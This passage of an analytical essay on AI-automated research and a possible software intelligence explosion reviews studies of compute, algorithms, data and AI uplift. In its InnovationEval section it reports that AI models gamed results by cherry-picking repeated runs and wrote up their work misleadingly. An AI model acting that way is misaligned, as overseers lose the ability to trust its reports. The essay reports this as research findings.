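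Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, put the compute-dependent share of the historical gain at "perhaps ~99%" and concluded that a software explosion would be harder to achieve than it might seem. He did not derive the figure. Multiplying the gains in the table gives between 670-fold and 3,900-fold for the compute-dependent advances and a little under threefold for the others. The first product is more than 99% of the sum of the two. But because the gains multiply one another, it makes more sense to count doublings, and the compute-dependent advances supply 86–89% of those.

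Sanderson and colleagues also trained two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They added one method at a time and counted how many training steps each modified model took to match the unmodified model's final score.

| Change to the model | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
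| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Last three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The two compute-dependent methods hurt the smaller model and had roughly no net effect on the larger one, as the team had predicted. But the combined gain from the compute-independent methods fell by almost half when the model doubled in size, which does not fit the idea that they help equally at every scale. Two entries for the larger model also look wrong. The versions with sparse attention and multi-query attention both scored better than the unmodified model, so by the team's definition their gains should be at least 1. Correcting these entries would strengthen the pattern the team expected.

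The tests cover only a twofold range of sizes, and the team stopped every run after 50,000 steps, although a full-size model of this kind needs about 600,000. The tests also leave out the two advances with the largest gains, mixture of experts and the Transformer. The team did not try mixture of experts at this scale, and every model was already a Transformer.

### What the sorting leaves open

The classes describe the scale at which an advance helps, which may not be the scale at which researchers found it. Sanderson and colleagues say that small experiments may often turn up compute-dependent ideas first. Josephson's post makes the stronger claim that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, but sorting advances into these classes does not establish that.

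The Transformer is a counterexample. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (not the Matthew Barnett who writes with Erdil) added up the computation behind every experiment in the paper that introduced the Transformer. The total was about 4 × 10^19 operations, on one machine with eight GPUs. A single H100 could do that in about 11 hours at full speed, or in one to three days at the utilisation that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining runs. The total leaves out unpublished experiments, but the most valuable advance on the list still seems to have come from what would now be a very small experiment.

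The sorting also mixes several kinds of benefit. Multi-query attention does not make training cheaper, but the team classed it as compute-dependent because its memory savings matter more as models grow. The team also favoured methods that recurred across successive generations of models such as GPT, Llama and DeepSeek. Developers of large models keep what works in large models, so this sample would rarely include methods that help only small ones, even if researchers could find many.

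### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured scale dependence more directly in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Ho and others had estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which innovations had produced that gain.

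They first removed innovations one at a time from a small model. Most of the components they tested, such as the normalisation method or the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the model during training), improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together made a small modern Transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network language researchers mostly used before the Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the innovations partly overlap. Adding estimates from the literature for better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and mixture of experts brought the total to about 76-fold, which is 290 times too small.

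They then trained LSTMs and Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extending the fitted curves gave an advantage of about 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets and 352-fold for an early-style Transformer at 2023 budgets. Improvements to the Transformer since 2017 helped about equally at every size tested.

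The other scale-dependent advance was a change in how developers divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised putting relatively little of any extra compute into data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that model and data should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. The correction gives a gain of about 3.7-fold at 2023 budgets and almost nothing at small scale. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error partly to the small training runs and partly to method, such as leaving some parameters out of the count. So small experiments did mislead the field here, but better analysis of the same runs might have caught some of the mistake.

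The two scale-dependent advances and a 2.6-fold gain from everything else multiply to about 3,360-fold, and the scale-dependent ones supply 88% of the doublings.

A lab that trained only small models would have seen much less progress. At 10^16 operations per run, Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from algorithms at perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from a decade of Moore's law. Measured in doublings, 20-fold is about 37% of the 3,360-fold gain. If software progress at a lab whose training runs had stopped growing were also 37% of the measured rate, Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r from OpenAI's inputs would drop from 0.96 to about 0.35, even before accounting for the lack of growth in experiment compute. This is only an illustration, because a frontier lab would be stuck at a far larger scale than 10^16 operations, and because one invention dominates the total. The small-scale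 figure also weakens Davidson's argument that better software reduces the compute experiments need, because if most of the gain appears only in large runs, the compute needed for small experiments has fallen much more slowly than the headline rate of software progress suggests.

The result depends on a long extrapolation. The fitted runs start at 10^16 operations, and the 2023 budget is 1.3 × 10^22, about a million times more. The two advances still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two curves by 25%. But few people have tried to scale up LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap. The accounting also leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained and relies on other people's estimates for data. It ends in 2023, before developers trained reasoning models.

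Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless think that Gundlach's team has shown conclusively that the usual formula is wrong. In that formula, AI capability is training compute, T, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, A, so better algorithms help without limit even if T never changes. They describe an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only while A is smaller than T. Once A reaches T, capability stays at T² until the lab has more training compute. Under this model, a lab that automated its research on fixed chips would make a burst of progress and then stop.

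They also suggest another reading of the same data, in which researchers may have produced algorithms that suit large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute had been fixed, they might have looked for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic labs do to some extent today. An AI system working on a fixed stock of chips would have good reason to do the same. The history of frontier models can't show which reading is right, because frontier labs have never had to work with fixed compute for long.

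### The matching growth rates

In their essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett noted that experiment compute and software efficiency were both growing three- to fourfold a year. This coincidence is more striking because both rates are the fastest of any software field they considered.

Under Ho and Whitfill's formula, matching growth in compute and software is weak evidence that research depends on compute. Suppose compute and software both grew 3.7-fold a year while research staff grew 2.3-fold, as at OpenAI. If research progress depended only on compute, r would have to be 1. If it depended only on researchers, r would have to be about 1.6. Both values are well within the published range, so the same growth rates are possible whether a fixed stock of chips would stop progress or make no difference to it.

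A common cause could also explain the match. Enthusiastic investors have paid for both chips and researchers since 2012, and software would have improved faster in AI than elsewhere even if the researchers had found the improvements mostly by thinking. AI attracted the most money, so one would expect it to top both lists.

Better algorithms could also lead to larger experiments. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saying that efficiency gains usually make companies spend more on training because a smarter model is worth so much to them. Software progress would then raise compute budgets, and the extra chips would allow larger experiments whether or not the research needs them. Peter Barnett found that the computation behind published innovations rises with the hardware their inventors had, which fits this explanation as well as it fits Erdil and Matthew Barnett's.

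Gundlach's results suggest that part of the match comes from how software efficiency is measured. If a Transformer's advantage over an LSTM widens with scale, efficiency measured against the LSTM rises whenever developers train a larger model, even if nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers appears to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer. They cite Whitfill, who argued that correcting for the link between compute and measured efficiency might cut the estimated progress by a factor of about ten.

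That makes the coincidence weak evidence about how research works. It could still point to a future slowdown, since software progress that comes from larger training runs would slow if the runs stopped growing.

### How laboratories use their compute

Press reports based on investor documents gave OpenAI's 2024 compute costs as $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving users, and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed that "several" meant two and so counted $2 billion for research, which brought the total for research and development to $5 billion. Most of the spending on final training runs, about half a billion dollars, went to GPT-4.5, which Epoch thinks occupied 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for three to five and a half months. The documents date from September 2024 and include projections for the last quarter.

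The budget does not show how large each experiment was, so the $4.5 billion spent outside the final runs could have paid for a few near-frontier tests or thousands of small ones.

A lab could gain little by moving chips between uses. If OpenAI had cancelled its final training runs, stopped serving users and put all the chips into the rest of its research, the compute for that research would have risen from $4.5 billion to $6.8 billion, or about 1.5-fold. In the CES function, that raises the ceiling on research input by the same factor, from 5 to about 7.5 at σ = 0.7. Automated researchers would need some of those chips to run.

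AI companies' compute has kept growing quickly since then. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, as of November 2026 Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI reported in September that OpenAI had committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. These figures cover all uses of compute, and nobody outside the companies knows whether the share for experiments has held steady. Computation has grown faster than spending because a dollar buys more of it each year.

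The industry as a whole is growing more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Frontier developers have been outgrowing the market by taking a larger share of it, which can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that most AI compute still goes elsewhere, and argued that continued scaling would require the world to build AI infrastructure faster than it does now, though annual investment is already close to $1 trillion. If the labs' growth falls towards the industry's rate, forecasters will get a better test than the coincidence Erdil and Barnett noticed. Software progress should slow within a few years if it depends on growing experiments, and should hardly change if it depends mostly on researchers.

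### Advances made with little compute

The best evidence against the need for large experiments is Peter Barnett's catalogue of 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He worked out from the original papers how much computation the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was. Researchers limited to the compute that trained GPT-2 in 2019 could have developed about half of the innovations, and researchers limited to eight H100s could also have developed about half. Nine took almost no computation because they are faster ways of doing mathematically identical work, which researchers can check without training a full model.

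Those nine matter for the feedback loop because they save chip time on experiments as well as on final runs. In Sanderson's tests, FlashAttention cut the training time of the 110-million-parameter model from 484 minutes to 320 without reducing the number of operations. Automated researchers could look for such improvements on fixed chips, although some need a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a technique for splitting training across many chips, took negligible computation but needed machines equivalent to about 50 H100s.

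Among innovations that used a significant amount of computation, that amount grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). Training compute for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, according to the estimate Gundlach and colleagues use. If both trends cover comparable periods, the typical successful experiment grew every year but shrank by almost 40% a year relative to the largest models. That rate falls between Whitfill and Wu's two assumptions about the size of experiments. If Barnett's trend continues, the median innovation of 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s. A cluster the size of GPT-4.5's could run 40 to 100 such projects at once.

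The catalogue has biases in both directions. Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers, so he missed failed attempts, earlier work that the inventors built on, later tests at larger scale, and innovations that companies keep secret. But the inventors had no reason to save compute, and under a tight limit they might have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones sooner. Counting innovations also gives them equal weight, although in Gundlach's accounting the Transformer alone, which took relatively little compute to develop, accounts for 72% of the doublings.

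DeepSeek is the usual example of a company that innovates with few chips. Its final run used 11 times fewer GPU-hours than Llama 3.1's, on weaker chips, and its model performed at least as well. But a final run uses only a small part of a company's research compute. If DeepSeek's took the same share as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, its research used between 12 and 29 million GPU-hours in total. DeepSeek's chief executive has said the company's problem is the ban on shipments of advanced chips, not money. Several of the methods it relied on, including mixture of experts, also work best at large scale.

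Denain and Wu point out that companies behind the frontier can also skip much of the exploration by reading the leaders' papers, training on their models' output, or knowing that something is possible. They expected these followers to spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs, and found this at MiniMax but not at Z.ai. To the extent that followers do save compute this way, their results are weak evidence about a software explosion, in which the leading lab has nobody to copy.

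### Finding, testing and using an idea

Compute could limit the loop at three points, with different effects on its speed and size. The evidence is strongest for the last, the use of an idea that researchers already have. Gundlach's measurements suggest that the Transformer helped far more in 2023 than in 2017, and by then everyone knew about it. If this were the only limit, automated researchers on fixed chips could progress quickly until they had found every improvement that their largest possible training run could use. Software feedback would then be modest in total, as Erdil and Barnett expect, even if it was fast while it lasted. A lab would have some room for larger runs, since OpenAI's whole research budget for 2024 could have paid for a run about ten times the size of all its final runs combined. Advances that reduce the compute needed to run finished models would also still help,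 because they let the same chips run more automated researchers. Multi-query attention doesn't reduce the compute needed for training, but in the original paper it made a model write text 12 times as fast.

Testing limits how quickly algorithms improve. Sanderson and colleagues quote Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, as saying that his researchers keep the ideas that do well at small scale, try those at medium scale, and take the survivors into larger experiments before adding them to the final model. Suppose a lab tries 100 ideas in runs that use one unit of compute each, the best 10 in runs that use 10 units each, and the best one in a run that uses 100. Finding the winner takes 300 units. A lab with better judgement might find the same winner among 10 ideas, test only one at medium scale, and use 120 units. That is a 2.5-fold reduction, close to what the best AI model achieved against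 human experts on Jaffe and Sherburn's small-scale problems. But the reduction can't exceed threefold unless the lab shrinks the final test or tries several ideas in the same large run. In a process like this, more and better researchers help up to a point, after which progress depends on how many large tests the lab can run.

Compute would be most restrictive if it limited the discovery of ideas, because extra researchers would then achieve little from the start. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms make small models worse and large ones better, so small-scale tests would miss them. Sparse attention and multi-query attention behaved somewhat like this in Sanderson's smaller model, where a researcher who looked only at the training score would have dropped both. Researchers still invented them because they could work out in advance that long texts and large models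 would need too much memory and time. Theory can therefore replace some experiments, though nobody knows how often.

Davidson made a similar point against Josephson's conclusion, arguing that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replied that labs' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is little next to the training of GPT-4 but a lot by the standards of a few years ago. He thinks they are big enough to reveal most compute-dependent effects. This reply considerably weakens the case for a tight limit. If 100 H100s are enough to recognise a promising idea, GPT-4.5's cluster could test between 400 and 1,000 ideas at a time, and a lab would need a great many good ideas before chips limited its progress.

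## How much software efficiency is left to gain

A lab will eventually run out of software improvements, however many experiments it can run. Forethought's August 2025 paper gives the example of a basic calculator, which no software could turn into a top human expert. The gap between current software efficiency and the maximum possible limits the total gain, even if the feedback loop accelerates at first.

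In Davidson and Houlden's simulations, the returns to labour fall steadily as software improves, reaching zero at the ceiling on software efficiency. The feedback loop accelerates only while the returns are above 1. If they start at the middle estimate of 1.2, they drop below 1 once software has covered a sixth of the distance to the ceiling. The middle estimate for that distance is 11 years of AI progress, so the loop would accelerate for a little under two years' worth of progress, roughly a 70-fold gain in effective compute, and then slow down. If the returns started at 2.4, it would accelerate for 58% of the distance.

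### What software progress consists of

In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho estimates that software improves tenfold a year, counting algorithms, data and training techniques together. He finds this rate puzzling. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate software should have become about a million times more efficient between them, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Ho thinks that most software progress comes from better data, and that much of the rest comes from a few algorithms whose advantage grows with the size of the training run.

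Researchers have measured some of these parts better than others. Gundlach and colleagues ran their own tests of algorithms, in small models, but took their figures for data from other papers. Researchers know least about post-training, the work done on a model after its main training run, because companies publish little about the compute it takes. Ho found one figure for its yearly gain, a threefold improvement that Anthropic called informal and did not explain. He and Arden Berg estimated that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on two benchmarks, but a single jump is weak evidence about the yearly rate.

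Most estimates measure all software gains together by comparing released models. A common method is to pick a level of performance and see how fast the compute needed to reach it falls. With few models to compare, this can give absurd answers. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, used about a fifth of the training compute and performed about as well, which extrapolates to a gain of more than 200 million-fold in a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025) got 16-fold a year instead of 60-fold by using the median trend. Its forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

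These methods measure how little compute a lab needs to match an existing model. The feedback loop also requires labs to use the same chips to build models more capable than any that exist.

### Progress bought with data

Ho's case for data draws on arguments by Beren Millidge. Developers used to train on raw web text but now use heavily filtered and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, including reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks that score a model's attempts automatically. Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025.

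Distillation shows how large the gains from data can be. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher model's ability with 3% of the training compute. But that figure leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Some studies that try to exclude distilled models also still find very fast progress. Ho isn't sure that data can account for the whole gain, but he thinks it is a better explanation than scale for why models improved over the past year, when training compute didn't grow much.

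If most of the progress comes from data, the software loop is weaker than the Jones equation suggests. Better software lets a chip run more automated researchers but does not produce more human experts to write and grade problems. The experts' work would limit progress much as a fixed stock of chips does. For example, if human-made data supplied a fifth of research input and the other weights shrank in proportion, Davidson and Houlden's middle value for the returns to labour would drop from 1.2 to 0.96, and the loop would no longer accelerate.

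Leaving out data probably also inflates the estimates of r. Ho and Whitfill calculate r from the growth of OpenAI's staff and compute alone, so they attribute to those two inputs gains that came from data the company bought from suppliers.

The gains from data may also run out. A commenter on Ho's essay on Epoch AI's Substack argued that returns to pretraining on public text had been diminishing severely for years. Synthetic data works best where answers are easy to check, as in software, and private data costs money. The commenter acknowledged that developers had found a new source of gains each time progress seemed about to slow, but thought many of these sources were running low. The commenter also expected labs to have spent tens of billions of dollars on custom environments for every kind of knowledge work by the time AI can automate research, and gave this as one of the main reasons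 not to expect a software-only singularity.

The spending figure is a forecast, and the argument is stronger against a large total gain than against a fast start. Labs that have already built good environments for every kind of office work will have fewer easy gains left. But after full automation, AI systems could build environments themselves, so human work would no longer limit the supply, at least where a computer can check the answers. Computers can check much of AI research, because a lab can measure whether a change makes a model train faster. Ho raises the possibility that better environments alone could cause an explosion, since they might improve models without larger training runs. His review still left him thinking an explosion less likely than before.

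### How far away the ceiling might be

Forethought estimates that, from the point when AI can do all AI research, software efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limit. Davidson and Houlden derived this range in two steps.

They first compared AI training with human learning. They assumed that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations and that the first AI able to automate research would take 10^28 operations to train. That leaves a gap of four orders of magnitude, which they widened to a range of two to six.

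They then guessed how far a learning system could improve on people.

| Source of improvement over human learning | Forethought's guess |
|---|---|
| More data than a person meets in a lifetime | 10- to 100,000-fold |
| Studying only relevant material | 3- to 10-fold |
| Better-prepared material | 3- to 300-fold |
| Freedom from the brain's physical limits | 3- to 100-fold |
| Going beyond the differences between people | 3- to 10-fold |
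| Better learning algorithms | 3- to 30-fold |
| Direct communication between copies of an AI | 3- to 10-fold |

These gains multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lower the upper end to 10 because they may have counted some gains twice. Including the first step brings the range to 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

The first three rows, all about data, account for about half of the low total and 60% of the high one. The largest guess applies a rule from language models to the brain. Chinchilla scaling calls for about 20 pieces of training data per parameter, but a brain has about 10^14 connections and takes in perhaps 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years. Davidson and Houlden concede that the best ratio for a brain could be completely different. They also call the distance to the ceiling a massive uncertainty and note that the gains would be much bigger than any on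 record. The largest gain they cite from Epoch AI is a hundredfold reduction over three years in the compute needed to match GPT-2.

Epoch AI's own models leave less room for software gains or let the user set the limit. GATE's default cap is four or five orders of magnitude above the software efficiency of early 2025, and Epoch AI's older *direct approach interactive model* also has a setting for the limit on algorithmic progress.

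Besiroglu and Erdil expect human-level AI to take far more compute, which by Forethought's method would leave more room for software to improve. If the first automated researcher takes 10^30 operations to train instead of 10^28, software can gain two more orders of magnitude in efficiency before it matches human learning.

How long a given gap would take to close depends on the current pace of software progress, which Ho estimates at twofold to fiftyfold a year (80% interval).

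| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Years of progress in a gap of two orders of magnitude | Years of progress in a gap of five |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 | 16.6 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 10.5 |
| 10-fold | 2 | 5 |
| 50-fold | 1.2 | 2.9 |

At today's pace of tenfold a year, two orders of magnitude of remaining software gains would last two years, and five would last five. If automation made software improve eight times as fast, a lab would use up two orders of magnitude in three months and five in seven and a half. If only two remain, the burst of progress would be short, and the lab would then need more chips.

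Even the low end of Forethought's range is far above the tenfold gain at which Erdil and Barnett expect the loop to fizzle out. Their forecast therefore depends on limited compute stopping the loop well before software efficiency nears its ceiling.

### Easy and hard improvements

The distance to the ceiling matters less if AI can find only some of the remaining improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI to a robot that picks the low apples on a tree quickly and cheaply but can't reach the high ones. In slightly different notation, their equation is:

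improvements left = q · e^(−aX − hH) + (1 − q) · e^(−hH)

- q is the share of improvements that AI can find.
- X is spending on AI, and H is spending on people.
- a and h are the rates at which AI and people find improvements per dollar.

People can find all of the improvements, so H appears in both terms. AI can find at most the share q, however much a lab spends on it. The cheapest plan is to spend on AI first and then switch to people. For example, suppose AI can find 40% of the improvements and works ten times as fast per dollar as people. The lab should switch once AI has found five-sixths of its share, or a third of all improvements. Spending more on AI after that could find at most another 7% of all improvements.

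In this model, each new generation of AI gives a one-time jump, and then progress returns to the pace that people set. Cunningham and Shetty contrast this with the usual models, where better AI speeds up research permanently. Those models describe software with a single number, so a lab ends up in the same position after an easy 1% gain as after a hard one.

A second version of the model adds a feedback loop, in which each generation's reach grows with the improvements found so far. Progress then sustains itself only if enough undiscovered improvements lie just beyond AI's present reach. METR measures AI ability by the length of task, in human working time, that a system can complete. By that measure, each doubling of task length has to improve AI research enough to produce more than one doubling in the next generation. A lab could therefore have ten orders of magnitude of software efficiency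 left to gain and still see the loop stall if the next improvements were all hard.

Much of their evidence comes from the contest to train NanoGPT as quickly as possible. METR (2026) considers such contests useful when the task resembles real AI research. From May 2024 to spring 2026, 77 records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes, an average of about 4.4% per record. One of the largest gains by people came from Muon, a new optimiser that cut the time by 21% and that developers of much larger models have since adopted. Four recent records list help from AI systems, and Cunningham and Shetty describe two of them. One replaced slow Python loops with faster library calls and saved about 1.2%, and the other combined two chip operations and saved about 0.9%. METR estimates that a 1% gain takes $2,500 of human labour, which makes each of the two worth $2,000 to $3,000.

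Karpathy's Autoresearch agent did better on his own small language-model project. In two days it tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut training time by about 11%. Karpathy called the changes real but not yet ground-breaking research. Cunningham and Shetty estimate in one passage that an AI agent can advance a well-studied problem by about as much as a week of professional work, and in another by about as much as a month. A second run of the agent gains less than the first, because the first has already made the easy improvements.

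Four records are a small sample, and the line between easy and hard improvements is blurry. Some of the biggest gains by people came from borrowing known techniques, including one bundle that saved 32%, and AI may soon be able to do the same. All of this evidence also predates the AI systems of late 2026, and the model itself predicts that a more capable generation would find another batch of improvements.

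Cunningham and Shetty's model, like the history of earlier research tools, supports modest feedback only while AI falls short of people, because fully automated research could achieve everything that people can. The model also leaves out compute for experiments.

### Falling prices

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. The full study, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), tracks the cheapest model that reaches a given score at each date, using five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill since 2023. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop.

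The feedback loop depends on running costs. Prices are a guide to those costs, but they also fall when chips get cheaper or when companies accept lower profits or larger losses. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article suggested that the curve would look much flatter if it included AI companies' losses. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen prices within six weeks.

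*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, gives the best available estimate of how much of the fall in prices comes from better algorithms. It found that prices fell five- to tenfold a year. The researchers then looked only at open models, to control for competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left about threefold a year for algorithms. Counted in doublings, threefold is about half to two-thirds of the fall they measured and a little over two-fifths of Roodman and Bye's 13-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the threefold figure with Epoch AI's estimate that the training compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, and with Amodei's guess of fourfold a year. The three figures are close, but this may be partly luck, because Epoch's is for training a model and the threefold figure is for running one.

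Roodman and Bye's data provide a rough check. Prices fall 66% a quarter when a model first reaches a given score, but two years later they fall 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new level of ability until competitors catch up, but according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, the study did not test this. If the premium has gone after two years, the slower rate should be closer to the fall in costs. Pplware reports the study's estimate that the price of computing fell 1.51-fold a year between 1940 and 2001. Dividing 4.7 by 1.51 leaves about threefold a year for software, though that hardware rate is old.

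The slowdown could also mean that the savings at any given level of ability start to run out after a couple of years. That would be evidence of limited room for further gains, at least in making existing abilities cheaper. We can't tell from prices alone which of the two explanations is right.

If software cut running costs threefold a year over the five years that Roodman and Bye consider, it cut them about 240-fold in total. That is hard to reconcile with a ceiling only 10 to 100 times above the software of 2021. It is weaker evidence about Forethought's range, which concerns how much more capable a model could become for the same training compute. Companies may also have trained their models to do well on these tests, in which case the cost of useful work has fallen more slowly than the cost of reaching a given score.

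## How much AI speeds up AI research today

Erdil and Barnett's forecast and Forethought's both begin when AI can do all the work of human AI researchers. AI can't do that yet, so nobody can check either forecast directly. But researchers have measured how well AI does research on its own and how much it speeds up the people who use it. AI still does research poorly on its own, yet METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, mostly because its staff use AI.

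### Research without human help

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results of InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether AI agents can invent a training method as good as one that people invented. The method to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper. Each model had a strong existing method to improve on, no internet access, and 3,000 GPU-hours, about a thousandth of what DeepSeek-V3's final training run took. It had to think of a new post-training method, write the code, run experiments, interpret the results and keep going until it succeeded or gave up.

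Sol made a small improvement, apparently by copying earlier methods it already had access to. Judged generously, its gain was 35% of SDPO's. But its method slowed training significantly, and Sol had raised its score by repeating nearly identical runs. When Epoch's team excluded the repeated runs and compared scores after similar training times, the gain fell to 15% of SDPO's. The lower figure is the better guide to progress because labs care about how much they gain from a given amount of chip time. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

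Both models overstated their results. Repeating a run many times and keeping the best score makes a useless method look better, because some runs do well by luck. The transcripts show that both models recognised this and did it anyway. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described in detail mechanisms that did very little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the research carefully. As long as that is true, the time people have for checking limits how much faster research can go.

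OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 while Epoch's team was finishing the study, and both models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning the method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short of the original result when Epoch's team gave it the text of the paper. Owen and Bye infer that AI still struggles both to come up with research ideas and to carry them out.

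InnovationEval covers only one problem so far. Its results look worse than Jaffe and Sherburn's, but Jaffe and Sherburn left the coding to a separate agent and tested a newer model. Owen and Bye write that recent models do far better on their task than models from a year earlier would have, and they plan to repeat the test as models improve.

In July 2026, other researchers had agents attempt the questions behind two unpublished papers, with the goal of writing a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. The agents had a virtual machine and web access. The original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would. The agents solved the engineering problems and proposed directions close to those the authors had taken, but their papers fell short of the standard. The agents' main weakness was judgement, since they could not tell when they had adequately solved a problem. Two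 papers are a tiny sample, and the graders may have been harder to please because they knew how they had approached the questions themselves.

A benchmark of 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning produced similar results. Agents had to improve one component of a system and show that the improvement held up in other settings and at other scales. They were better at tuning than at inventing methods, and were far from reliably beating human-designed methods.

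These results support Erdil's view that a researcher's whole job is hard to automate, and fit Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model. But they are better evidence about when full automation will arrive than about how strong the feedback loop will be.

### How much AI helps people

METR has tried several ways of measuring uplift, the factor by which AI tools speed up someone's work. In its early 2025 experiment, software developers who used AI took 19% longer to finish their tasks (95% interval 2% to 39%). A later version (METR 2026) found some evidence of a speed-up, but METR trusted the data much less. It had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed the mix of developers and tasks in the study. It also could not reliably measure how long developers spent on a task when they ran several agents at once. METR thinks AI probably helps developers more than it did in early 2025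 but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

Surveys give higher numbers. METR (2026) asked people how much AI had changed the value and speed of their work. The median answer was between 1.4-fold and twofold for value, depending on how the question was asked, and threefold for speed. METR expects speed to overstate value. One reason could be that people use AI for extra work they would not otherwise have bothered to do. When asked about value with the same wording for each date, respondents reported a 1.3-fold gain for March 2025 and a twofold gain for March 2026, and they expected a 2.5-fold gain by March 2027. The remembered gain for 2025 seems to conflict with the experiment, in which AI slowed people down, although the two studies had different participants.

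According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its engineers each produced about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

In July, METR (2026) modelled what the eightfold rise could mean for a researcher who splits the day between coding and other work. If the two kinds of work are strong complements, with σ below about 0.5, AI must have made coding at least 23 times faster. Researchers would then spend only about a third as much time coding and use the time saved for whatever was holding them up, such as planning experiments. Their overall uplift would be 2.75-fold. If the two kinds of work substitute for each other easily, with σ at 3, researchers would write only 4.2 times as much code per hour but would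 code almost all day, nearly twice as many hours as before. The same eightfold rise is compatible with very different values of σ. Erdil and Barnett's σ is for researchers and compute rather than two kinds of work by the same person, but forecasters face a similar problem there.

Anthropic's staff report even larger gains. In informal Slack polls in October, employees who used its most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and because an individual's gain is not the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier survey at Anthropic for its small sample,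 framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's largest study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), avoids these problems by measuring the company's models. It draws on eleven weeks of work at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. The team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

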